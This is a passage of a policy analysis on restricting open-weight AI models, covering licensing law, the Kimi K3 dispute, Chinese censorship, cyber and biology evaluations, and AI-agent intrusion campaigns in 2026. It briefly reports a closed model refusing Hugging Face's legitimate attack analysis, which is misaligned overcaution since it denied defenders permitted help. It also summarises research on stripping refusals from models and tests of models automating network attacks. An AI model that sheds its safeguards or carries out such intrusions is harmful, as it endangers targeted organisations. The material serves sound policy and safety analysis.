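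Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. American courts have required such protections before, for example when cities and states licensed films. Officials had to decide quickly, and a judge had to be able to review a refusal promptly. Under similar rules for AI, officials could delay a dangerous release, but a court would make the final decision. The First Amendment is therefore more likely to limit how the United States restricts weights than to prevent it from restricting them.

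### The dispute over Kimi K3

When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, US officials accused it of stealing American technology through distillation, by training K3 on the outputs of Fable 5. "Open source is not open season on American IP," said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Moonshot denied the accusation, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, by the technology policy scholar Mark MacCarthy.

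The timing makes the accusation doubtful. Fable had been available for three days in June and about two weeks in July before Moonshot launched K3, which left very little time to collect its answers and train a model of that size on them. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher". Moonshot could still have used older American models, and Anthropic has often complained of such copying by Chinese companies.

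The industry letter that Microsoft published a week later defended distillation as a common and legitimate technique. The signatories accepted that unlawful copying from closed models was a real problem but wanted targeted legal remedies for it. MacCarthy suggests that a company with a complaint should go to the International Trade Commission, which can bar infringing imports. That might not work for a downloaded model, because a federal appeals court held in 2015 that the commission's authority over imports does not extend to digital files sent over the internet.

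Distillation affects American companies' profits and how fast Chinese developers catch up. It does not directly affect how dangerous K3 is, because the weights would be equally useful to a criminal if Moonshot had trained them without distillation. Officials presented the problem as theft, which made it easy for opponents to treat the whole dispute as protectionism.

According to MacCarthy, officials suggested export controls (which he finds a puzzling way to restrict imports), a ban on Chinese models in government systems, warning letters to companies, and disclosure requirements. They also suggested declaring a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and restricting transactions that involve Chinese models. Harvard Law Review notes that this act does not allow the president to restrict "informational materials", so the publisher or users of the weights would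 have a defence in court that doesn't depend on the First Amendment.

Congress could avoid that problem with a new law, as it did with TikTok. In 2024 it barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing the app unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. The government then repeatedly postponed enforcement because it lacked the political will to remove a popular Chinese product. That may be a better guide to how it would treat Chinese AI models than any argument about free speech.

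### What can each measure stop once copies exist?

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after publication, but only at stages where a government can block access. Controls on the download itself would be a poor choice. An article in Just Security on software exports explains that they would require developers to check the identity of everyone who wanted the model, which would end open access, and would do little about domestic misuse.

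| Measure | What it can stop once copies exist | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on import or use | Use by businesses and agencies that obey the law | Secret use at home, and any use abroad |
| Origin label | Use by customers who did not know a model was foreign | Deliberate use |
| Limits on hosting platforms | Easy downloads for casual users | Use of saved copies, downloads from foreign sites |
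| Limits on cloud providers | Large-scale use on rented machines within the country | Use on private hardware or foreign clouds |
| Testing before release | Nothing, though a failed test can prevent the first copy | Releases by developers outside the government's reach |
| Testing after release | Nothing directly, though it can guide the other measures | Use of existing copies |

A ban on use has the most obvious weakness. The AI reporter Tony Peng argues that it would keep the weights from legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download them. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, compares this argument to the claim that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Governments ban guns anyway, and it saves lives. They also ban child sexual abuse images, a closer parallel because people can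 copy them for free. Those laws have driven this material off mainstream websites and let the police arrest people who possess it, though they have not eliminated it.

A ban on model weights, like the ban on abuse images, would deter some criminals by making the material harder and riskier to get. But abuse images have no legitimate users, while a capable AI model has millions of potential ones, so a ban on models would do far more harm for each criminal it deters. It would also do little to stop the attacker who worries governments most, a skilled group in a foreign country that has kept a copy.

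MacCarthy wants to ban only models that have failed a safety assessment, and to enforce the ban through companies such as Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A hosting platform like Hugging Face can remove a file in minutes, but anyone with a copy can upload it elsewhere, including to Chinese sites that American courts don't control. Compressed to four bits per weight, K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

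Running a model this large is much harder than storing it, so most users will rent machines. A law could require cloud companies to check who rents large amounts of computing power and to refuse to host a banned model as a service. This is the most promising measure to apply after release because it still works once everyone has the files. Its main weakness is that cloud companies usually don't inspect what customers run on rented machines, and businesses would object on privacy grounds if they did. Attackers could also rent from a country without such a law, or use a smaller model that runs on their own hardware.

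Origin labels would mostly protect buyers. A hospital might want to know that its American medical assistant is a fine-tuned Chinese model, because the model could have inherited political censorship or hidden flaws. Someone planning a crime will ignore the label. Labels would also be hard to check, because a model's ancestry is difficult to trace. Banning a model from government systems has a similarly narrow purpose. It protects the government's data and depends very little on other people's behaviour.

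Only testing before release can keep a dangerous model from spreading at all. MacCarthy proposes testing whether each sufficiently capable model, open or closed, could help with hacking or biological weapons or escape human control. Developers could sell in the American market only if their models passed. One objection is that anyone can remove an open model's safeguards after the test. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese model without its safeguards how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards, so the possibility of removal is no reason to leave them out.

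That reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because closed providers can still monitor use and close accounts. A better response is to test an open model after fine-tuning it to be harmful, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Market access gives Washington some influence over Chinese developers, but perhaps less than MacCarthy hopes. Many of their American users pay them nothing, and Li Zixuan of Z.ai has said that American customers don't accept its hosted service. A Chinese company that ignored an American test might lose more fame than income. MacCarthy does have a good answer to the complaint that testing would be unfair, since China already requires developers to pass a review before they offer a model to the Chinese public. He also wants the two governments to cooperate on testing, ideally through an international agency. American government researchers had completed a preliminary analysis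 of K3 by early August, so they can test a Chinese open model without its developer's help. But the weights were already public by then, and the analysis could only warn people.

### What Europe requires

The European Union already requires something like MacCarthy's testing. Its AI Act regulates companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. Developers do not have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model if they publish the weights under a free and open-source licence and explain the architecture and permitted uses. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

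The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the compute threshold in the Chinese draft. By the same rule of thumb as before, Kimi K3.1 Pro would pass the European threshold after about 16 trillion tokens of training, and developers usually report training such models on more. The Act therefore almost certainly covers it, even if China's compute threshold does not.

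The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model (including adversarially), reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Applying the same duties to open and closed models is simple and fair, but some of them suit open models badly. Protecting weights against theft is useful only until the developer publishes them, and a developer may never hear about an incident on someone else's computer. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw or recall a model. Such an order could end all use of a closed model within hours, whereas with Kimi K3.1 Pro it could remove the official download but leave every other copy working.

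Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The threshold is sensible for a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its notes, but it also means that someone who uploads a version without safeguards will usually not count as its developer under the Act, so the police would have to use other laws.

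Özcan and colleagues judged in July 2025 that existing rules were not equipped for the risks of open weights. The EU's AI Act still shows that a group of democracies can impose safety duties on open developers without banning them. It is less clear that the EU can make a Chinese company such as Moonshot comply. The Commission can fine Moonshot, but it may have trouble collecting the fine if the company has no offices or paying customers in Europe.

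### The case for American open models

In June 2026, Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said in Schneider's *Emergency Pod* (2026) that he could not see how the US government could permit an open model as capable as Mythos after what it had done to Anthropic. He suggested that in about eight months, when open developers caught up, the government might tell them to stop. But by August, according to MacCarthy, the administration had apparently left open-weight models out of its voluntary safety review.

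MacCarthy thinks this makes no sense and attributes it partly to lobbying by Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got into another company's systems during a security test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor. Planning to publish a model's weights is hardly a reason to test it less. The signatories of the Microsoft letter don't really disagree, since they count rigorous testing among the advantages of openness.

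They have a stronger case against a ban. Open models let start-ups, universities and hospitals adapt AI to their own needs and keep their data on their own machines. They also reduce dependence on a few providers. Under the June order, Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable in one evening because of a dispute they had nothing to do with. The government could not have cut off a hospital that ran an open model on its own servers. Open weights are hard to police because they are independent of government, but that independence also has some value for people in a country whose checks on executive power have weakened.

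Open models can also help with defence. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July, Hugging Face asked an American closed model to help analyse the attack. The model misclassified the request as hacking and refused. Hugging Face then analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, which it ran on its own machines. This is only one case, and a closed provider could give trusted defenders a version with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic did with Mythos. But a small company under attack may not have time to apply for access.

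Dean Ball has argued that open weights discourage investment in frontier models and could end with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that this argument misunderstands how markets create value, and recommends a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread. So far, companies with closed models have kept raising and spending enormous sums while open competitors followed a few months behind, which doesn't fit Ball's claim about investment very well.

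An argument about China has probably had more influence in Washington. Most countries can't afford to build a frontier model, and many will adapt an open one. Schiffer warns in Just Security that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would steer those countries towards Chinese models. This seems right for now. A ban on American releases would do little to hinder an attacker who can download a better Chinese model.

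The same reasoning would support restriction if Beijing stopped new Chinese releases. The next American release could then be the most capable open-weight model in the world, and a decision in Washington to test it or hold it back would affect what attackers everywhere could get.

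## Can people in closed societies obtain and run these models too?

Some of those attackers live under closed governments, which, according to the exposure argument, are better able to stop them. Premise 2 is that anyone can obtain published weights, and premise 5 is that closed governments can protect their own territory from the harm. If a programmer in Shanghai or Moscow can download the same model as one in Berlin and run it unnoticed, that protection has a large gap.

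### How weights reach people in China

China blocks Hugging Face, but users can easily get around the block. pyVideoTrans, a video translation program, is set to download AI models from a Chinese mirror of the site, though its developers warn that the mirror often fails or limits downloads. Alibaba runs a domestic alternative called ModelScope. According to Xinference's *Download Sources*, the program, which runs AI models, switches to ModelScope automatically on any computer that uses Simplified Chinese, so some users may never notice that Hugging Face is blocked.

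China's block on Hugging Face once left people there with much less choice. ChinaTalk's *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China's ML Development + Jordan at APEC* reported that a search of Gitee, a Chinese code-hosting site, found about 200 copies and variants of Meta's Llama, compared with more than 9,000 on Hugging Face. The Chinese platform ModelScope was then less than a year old and had just over 1,000 models of all kinds.

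Foreign open-weight models have still reached users in China. Many Chinese developers built their first language models on Llama, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), and Jin and colleagues found that programmers in China widely adopted American open models. Scientists there use foreign open models too. Among 2026 papers that relied on a single model family, Dunivin estimates that 15.0% of those with a Chinese affiliation used an open-weight family from outside China. The share was not much higher, at 18.5%, among those with no visible link to China.

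Even closed foreign models reach Chinese users. Engineers at Chinese technology companies told WIRED that they preferred Anthropic's Claude for writing code. Anthropic bars users in China, but resellers supply access on a black market (WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*). Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, so people in China don't need to get those from abroad.

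Chinese law concentrates on AI services offered to the public. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the main duty in the Interim Measures of 2023: a company whose AI service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration before launch. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that 611 services and 306 apps had completed this registration by November 2025. Someone who runs Qwen on her own computer does not have to register, but the police can still arrest her for what she does with its answers.

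### Russian companies run Chinese and American models

Russia shows how a closed system can depend on other countries' open weights. Its largest internet company, Yandex, published its own model with 80 billion weights in September 2026, under a licence that allows free commercial use, according to *俄Yandex互联网公司开发出大语言模型Alice AI Foundation LLM* (2026), an article from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. But Russian businesses also want stronger models, and sanctions and security concerns limit their access to American services.

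Russian businesses have turned to Chinese models that run on Russian servers. The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026) cites figures that cloud companies gave the newspaper Kommersant. Customers of MTS Web Services used 400 billion tokens from Chinese models in the first half of 2026, 11 times as many as in all of 2025. The newspaper's separate figures for Qwen, GLM and Kimi add up to 434 billion, which is more than that total, so they probably cover a longer period. Customers on Yandex's platform used 597 billion tokens from all models in the same half-year. According to Sputnik, Yandex's own models accounted for 54%, Qwen for 21.2%, DeepSeek for 13.5% and OpenAI's gpt-oss for 7.5%.

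The last share comes to about 45 billion tokens from an American model running on a Russian company's servers, in a country under American sanctions, where OpenAI cannot switch it off.

A report by the Valdai Club, a Russian foreign-policy forum, attributes the appeal of Chinese models partly to Russia's long-standing shortage of computing power. According to Sputnik, Chinese companies have learned to run large models on whatever mix of chips they can get, and the forum's experts hope Russian developers can do the same. The allegations that the Chinese military used Llama suggest that a closed government can also benefit directly from foreign weights, even while it worries about what its citizens do with them.

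These figures cover businesses that rent computing from large Russian companies, which the state can easily supervise. They don't include people who run a model at home. Home use is what would test premise 5, and it leaves no record with a cloud provider.

### One graphics card or a rack of servers

The larger a model is, the fewer people can run it at home. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026) ran four models, one at a time, on a single consumer graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory. Two of them were versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, which has 74 billion weights. Nvidia had compressed most of these to two bits each, and at that size all of them would take up about 18.5 gigabytes. A well-equipped gaming computer can therefore run a fairly capable model without an internet connection.

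Kimi K3.1 Pro needs much more hardware. Its 2.8 trillion weights take up 5.6 terabytes in the usual format, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Even the 1.4-terabyte compressed version would take 44 cards like Ko's to hold. A more practical minimum is a server with eight of Nvidia's largest data-centre chips. Webster writes that running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars in hardware.

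A patient user might manage with less. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a post on Hugging Face, proposes a second-hand server that keeps most of the model in ordinary memory. This could work because K3.1 Pro activates only about 104 billion of its weights for each token, or 52 gigabytes at four bits each. The server could read at most about 400 gigabytes a second from memory, so it could produce no more than eight tokens a second, and probably fewer. That would be enough for someone who wants answers to a few questions, but an AI agent that needed ten million tokens to break into a network would take at least two weeks.

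Nearly all private individuals, in open and closed societies alike, therefore can't run the strongest models on their own hardware. Companies, universities, state agencies and criminals with plenty of money can. Everyone else has to rent servers, and the political system makes some difference to that. A Chinese cloud company must give the authorities its customer records on demand, and no independent court will intervene. A user in Shanghai could rent servers abroad, but the payment and the traffic would have to cross a border that the state monitors. Police in Berlin need better grounds to see what a cloud company's customers are doing.

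This advantage nearly disappears for a model that fits on one graphics card, because a computer running it offline sends no traffic to monitor. The Chinese police may still catch the user later, when she posts something, messages an accomplice or attacks a server, because her accounts are tied to her real identity. They can also frighten people with severe punishments. These powers work best against acts the government is looking for, and it has more reason to look for a protest in Shanghai than for an attack on a hospital in Brazil.

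### Censorship as a safeguard

Beijing also wants models to have a political safeguard that democracies don't ask for. The Interim Measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or separatism. By that standard, a model that describes the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square is faulty, much as one that explains how to make nerve gas would be anywhere.

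Several studies have measured how Chinese models answer political questions. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the time (DeepSeek refused 36%), while none of the other five refused more than 2.8%. Some answers were false, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on less sensitive topics, so weaker technology can't explain most of it.

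In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of political activity the models refuse to help with. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful activities and changed only the names of the cities and the government. Some requests involved organising other people, and others only expressed an opinion. The table gives the share of English-language requests that four Chinese and four American models refused.

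| Type of request | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Set in an invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Organising other people | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Expressing an opinion | 32.6% | 0.5% |

Kimi K2.6, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but declined to do so for a Chinese city. The Chinese models refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government, compared with 42% of requests only to criticise it. Earlier research found that Chinese social media censors had the same priority. They allowed many complaints but removed posts that could lead people to act together.

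When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the difference between Chinese and foreign settings was 42 percentage points smaller, partly because the models often evaded requests instead of refusing them, for instance by sending the user to official channels. American models also refused more often when a request concerned China, so the developer's nationality explains only some of the pattern.

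A download includes only part of this censorship. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes Xi Jinping. Such refusals were rare, at 18 in 23,736 attempts, and Kimi K2.6 refused on some services but not others. That suggests a filter on the provider's servers, which users would avoid by running the weights themselves. But earlier research described in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek's R1 also has censorship in its weights, and that this censorship carries over to models that other developers train on R1's outputs.

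### How much of it comes off

Users can remove political refusals about as easily as other refusals, because in both cases the model usually still contains the knowledge. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, compiled more than 1,500 facts about subjects such as Tiananmen and the treatment of Uyghurs. Over ten attempts at each question, one small Qwen model's answers included 26% of these facts. After further training on honest answers about unrelated subjects, its answers included 73%. The new training data contained none of the facts, so they must already have been in the model. Simpler methods worked on larger models too, including DeepSeek-R1, though none removed every falsehood.

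Users can remove a model's political censorship without removing its other safeguards. In *Refusal Steering* (2025), researchers greatly reduced a Qwen model's political refusals, and the model kept 99% of its performance on a test of resistance to harmful requests. A dissident could therefore have a model that discusses the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown freely but still refuses to help build a bomb.

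Refusals are easier to remove from a model than opinions. Ko, a researcher and member of Taiwan's parliament, compared a recent Qwen model with a version that someone else had altered to stop it refusing. When asked about 1989, the original refused to answer 23 of 27 times, while the altered version never refused. But the altered version still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China 98% of the time when the statement was in the simplified characters used on the mainland, and about 80% of the time when it was in English or the traditional characters used in Taiwan. It also sometimes used the Party's own names for the events of 1989.

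Some of this bias probably comes from the text that models learn from, which would explain why it also affects American models. Nvidia's unaltered Bolt gave a 91% probability to "yes" for the same statement in simplified characters and 6% in traditional ones. In a sample of 740,000 Chinese web documents, Ko found Beijing's preferred terms 3.7 times as often in simplified text about Taiwan as in traditional text. Four sentences of instructions telling the altered Qwen that Taiwan is a sovereign state brought nearly all its answers on the subject into line with Taiwan's position. But a user can write such instructions only if she knows what the model gets wrong, and a reader in Shanghai who has only ever seen the official version may not.

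Premise 3 therefore applies to the Chinese government's safeguards as well as everyone else's. A closed government has more to lose from publishing weights, because its citizens can use them to get around political controls that an open government does not want.

### Do dissidents with open models threaten the Party?

Webster thinks the Communist Party has little to fear from this, mainly because officials already watch the platforms that dissidents would need. He adds that the models have some political discipline built into their weights and that the best ones need very expensive hardware. He also argues that if discontent were too widespread for the police to contain, the regime would be in danger with or without AI.

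The second and third of these reasons are weak. The political discipline lasts only until someone downloads an altered version. Hardware costs protect the Party from a dissident who needs Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a model that runs on one graphics card can write a leaflet or summarise a banned book. Webster is right about mass discontent, but the question is whether AI could help discontented people become a movement in the first place.

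His point about the platforms is enough to support the argument by itself. People join a protest when they expect many others to join, and they learn this from each other. A model can draft a petition, but people can't use it to find out who else will sign, and it doesn't protect someone who posts the petition from an account in her own name. The refusals that Liu and colleagues measured are a minor obstacle by comparison, since Chinese citizens could write petitions before they had chatbots.

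Open models may affect what people know more than what they can organise. Much censorship works by making information inconvenient to find, which deters the many people who are only mildly curious, though not the determined few. A downloaded model removes most of that inconvenience for anyone who owns the hardware, because it can answer a question about the 1989 Tiananmen protests at home, without a search history or a foreign website. This could slowly change opinions without producing the revolt that Webster considers. His argument also depends on China's unusually tight control of its platforms, so it should be less reassuring to closed governments that control their internet less tightly.

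### What a domestic ban would stop

A closed government could go further and ban private use of powerful open-weight models. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 groups worldwide could use such a model for a serious attack across borders, and that 50 of them live in the country with the ban. If the ban stops 80% of those 50, it stops 40 groups and leaves 960, so the cross-border threat falls by 4%. If attackers choose their victims without regard to distance, the country is only 4% safer, and a perfect ban would make it 5% safer.

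In this calculation, the political system affects only the share of local attackers that the ban stops. If an open government faced the same 50 groups and could stop only 40% of them, its ban would reduce the threat by 2%. The closed government's stricter policing would reduce it by two more percentage points.

Even 80% is probably too high. A ban most easily stops people who obey the law or lack the skill to evade it, and few capable attackers do either. Some will already have copies. A government may also tolerate hackers who attack only foreigners.

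The ban would help even less against a catastrophe that takes only one success. If each of the 1,000 groups had a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a pandemic, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63.2%. With 960 groups, it would be 61.7%.

The example is misleading if attackers are concentrated in one place or differ greatly in skill. A country with 300 of the 1,000 groups would remove 24% of the threat with the same ban. Stopping one expert team might also reduce the threat more than stopping a hundred amateurs. Attackers may also prefer victims in their own country. A fraudster who speaks only Chinese will mostly cheat Chinese speakers, so a Chinese ban would protect China more than the example suggests.

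The biggest exception is harm that requires someone to be in the country. Suppose 60 groups could plant a bomb in the capital, and 50 of them live in the country. The same ban would stop 40 of the 60, or two-thirds. A closed government also counts illegal strikes and underground political parties as threats, and these need people in the country too, so its ban would work far better against its own opponents than against a hacker abroad.

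## Who is harmed by misuse, and who copes better?

A ban at home does little to stop attackers abroad, so how much a country suffers depends mainly on what those attackers can do with open-weight models, whom they attack, and how quickly the victims recover. Premise 4, applied to misuse, is that a model without its safeguards can do grave harm. There is now good evidence of harm from hacking, but much less evidence of harm from biological misuse. Most of the evidence about victims comes from open countries, because closed countries publish very little about their breaches.

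### The joint test of Kimi K3

In July 2026, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 but before it published the weights, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model's hacking ability. One of their tests was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent security flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must write the most powerful code it can to exploit the flaw. It earns credit for each of 16 achievements, from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

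*China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% in cyberattack ability, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%. The score counts partial progress, so K3 couldn't necessarily break into a third of its targets. K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading models achieved it on 20 on average. That difference matters more than the gap in overall scores to a criminal who needs a finished exploit.

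The other test, called The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on average K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best US models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven of ten.

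Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 45%. If the true rate is 10%, an attacker who can try 22 times has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, though on a real network the failed attempts might alert someone. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberate path for the attacker to follow. The attacker also started with access to the network.

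UK AISI and CAISI describe their results as preliminary. Because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, they ran only some of their usual tests, and K3's overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, which ordinary customers can't do. A criminal can use all of K3's ability but only what the provider's filters let through from a closed model, so the practical gap between K3 and the American models is smaller than the scores suggest.

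AISI planned to retest K3 once the weights were public. By late November, the blog where AISI announces its results listed neither that retest nor any test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the public has only Moonshot's own figures for how well the newer model hacks.

### How many months behind?

Open models' lag behind closed ones gives defenders time. If only closed models can find a certain kind of flaw, companies can look for it and fix it before open models catch up.

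In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated networks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a cyber lag of six to seven months as of October 16, when GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on its cyber index. The two organisations used different tests, so these figures don't show that the lag grew over the summer. Epoch AI's average lag for general ability is four months, which is shorter than its cyber lag and equal to the low end of AISI's range.

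The lag could soon become more important. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, from two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it doesn't assume that open-weight models will repeat them. A lag of six or seven months would put GLM-5.3, released in September, level with closed models from February or March, just before those jumps. Two models have since solved the hardest simulated network AISI has built, which has no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded on December 1 with a warning to all organisations, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). If open-weight models follow with the usual lag, anyone will be able to download a model with similar ability by about the middle of 2027.

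Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives it 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview and about 40% for the two strongest models then on general sale. These findings may both be right, because the companies tested how well models investigate incidents and find flaws, whereas ExploitBench tests how well they turn a known flaw into an attack. If GLM-5.2 is nearly as good as its rivals at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them, that favours defenders, who need to find flaws to fix them but don't need to exploit them.

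Lower prices narrow the gap between open-weight and closed models for attackers who want quantity. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker willing to target any badly protected organisation may do better with seventy DeepSeek attempts than with one Claude attempt, for about the same money.

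### Biological misuse

The evidence on biological weapons comes almost entirely from tests. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. A developer can no longer enforce such safeguards once it publishes the weights.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its dual-use biology tasks, which have both peaceful and harmful applications, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Both groups tested the model as Z.ai released it, before anyone tried to remove its refusals.

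A model may agree to help with a harmful task without being much use. In a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks that resembled part of the work of making a virus. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks, but the differences could be due to chance. The trial is better evidence than any multiple-choice test because participants had to carry out the laboratory work themselves. But it tested models from mid-2025, and today's open-weight models are far more capable.

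Misuse is also a concern for specialised models that design proteins, whose weights scientists publish. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering these models' training data removed hazardous abilities with little effect on others, but that fine-tuning might restore the hazardous ones. It also tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild such a model from its published paper. If they can, keeping the model's weights private will give less protection than its makers hope.

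There appears to be no public record of a biological attack that used an open-weight model, so premise 4 is a forecast for biology. It is reasonable to worry about because the possible harm is so large.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

The hacking, by contrast, has already happened. Much of it involved ARTEX, a free program that directs several AI agents through a break-in, from studying the target to copying its data. Its author published it in July 2026 for penetration testing, in which a company pays people to attack its systems. ARTEX runs on whichever model the user connects.

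Seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches in late September and early October, and the security company CrowdStrike found ARTEX files on the attackers' servers (Vehent, 2026, *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*). On October 21, Microsoft reported that a group aligned with the Chinese state had used ARTEX to attack customers of ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. The group targeted hundreds of organisations and gained privileged access to some of them (Arghire, 2026, *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks*).

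CrowdStrike then described a campaign by another China-linked group, which it calls Vapor Panda. In the 11 days from October 17, the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) lists foreign ministries on several continents, an interior ministry in the Middle East, and American defence, nuclear and pharmaceutical companies as targets. A person still directed the AI agents. Trent's *ARTEX at Scale* (2026) reports that in one break-in, planning alone used about 1.4 billion input tokens.

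Government agencies also reported a wider increase in attacks. The NCSC saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, although one breach at a shared supplier could produce many reports. In *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), the FBI warned of campaigns since at least October against governments, police forces and other critical organisations worldwide. ("Super intelligence" is the current US administration's official term for AI.) The FBI named no victims, but the American cybersecurity agency CISA said that week that it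 had responded to "numerous" such attacks, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).

Only some of these reports connect the attacks to open-weight models.

| Who reported it | Scale | Connection to open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC | "Marked rise", no figures | Blames cheap open models or illegal resellers of access to hosted models, without saying how much is due to each |
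| Japan's privacy regulator | 830 reports in 16 days | None |
| FBI | No count | None |
| CrowdStrike, on Vapor Panda | Over 200 organisations targeted | Mainly DeepSeek, plus an unidentified commercial model |
| Vehent | Seven South Korean firms and the ConnectWise customers | Attributes the attacks to mid-tier open-weight models |

Even the DeepSeek connection is weaker than it looks, because DeepSeek sells a hosted service as well as publishing its weights. Public accounts of the campaign don't establish which one Vapor Panda used. If it ran the model on its own machines, nobody could have cut it off. If it used the hosted service, DeepSeek could have closed the account, and the open weights made no difference.

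### What did open weights add?

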